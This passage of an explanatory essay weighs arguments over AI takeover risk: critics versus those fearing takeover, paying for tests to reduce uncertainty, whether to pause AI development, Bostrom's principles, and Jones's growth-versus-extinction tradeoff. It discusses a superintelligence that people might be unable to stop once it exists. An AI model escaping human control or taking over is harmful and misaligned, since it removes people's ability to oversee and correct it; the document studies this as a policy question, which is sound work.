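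Some critics think measures like these would be enough. They argue that AI can threaten humanity only if people are reckless, foolish or malicious, so governments should address those failings and needn't spend much on preventing AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues, who examine this argument, agree that addressing those failings would reduce many serious risks, but point out that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also warn that humanity might get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

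Both sides also have reason to pay for tests that would reduce their uncertainty. Suppose a donor with $1 billion can remove 0.025 percentage points of risk by working on pandemics. Spending the money on an AI safety method would remove 0.1 points if the method works, but there is only a 10% chance that it does, so on average it would remove 0.01. Without more information, the donor should choose pandemics. But if a $50 million test could show for certain whether the method works, the donor could run it before choosing. The average risk removed would then be about 0.031 points, nearly a quarter more than from pandemic work alone, even after paying for the test.

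Real tests are rarely decisive, but several would help. Larger laboratory trials could show whether newer models help people make viruses, and experiments could measure how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of it. The sceptics in the 2023 debate gave weight to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, so they have reason to support such tests.

### Slowing AI down

The two sides still disagree about whether to slow AI development. Vaccines and secure software are useful even if superintelligence never arrives, whereas a long pause would mean giving up medical and economic benefits to prevent something critics think may be impossible. People who fear a takeover consider those losses small compared with the danger.

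Bostrom's advice to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones is hard to apply to AI, which could be both. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, calls the principle "hard to disagree with" but says the book gives little idea of which technologies to slow down or how. A reader of *Against Maxipok* raised a similar problem with Bostrom's maxipok rule. The reader argued that slowing AI might reduce existential risk, but so might pressing on in the hope of making AI safe before less careful developers build it, and the rule can't help anyone who doesn't know which would.

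Some sceptics may be closer to supporting a pause than they sound. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the danger of an all-powerful malevolent computer was "don't build one", and Richards and colleagues expect people to have several chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues say the 2023 call for a six-month pause can be seen as applying this idea. They doubt that people could still intervene effectively once a superintelligence existed. If they are right, anyone relying on intervention would need to decide beforehand what evidence should make developers stop.

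People who agree on the probability might still disagree about what to do. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra wealth, they should accept a risk of extinction of up to 33%. If extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich, the limit falls to 2% or lower, but it rises again to about 25% if AI also halves death rates. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on how much they value extra wealth and whether they expect AI to reduce death rates.
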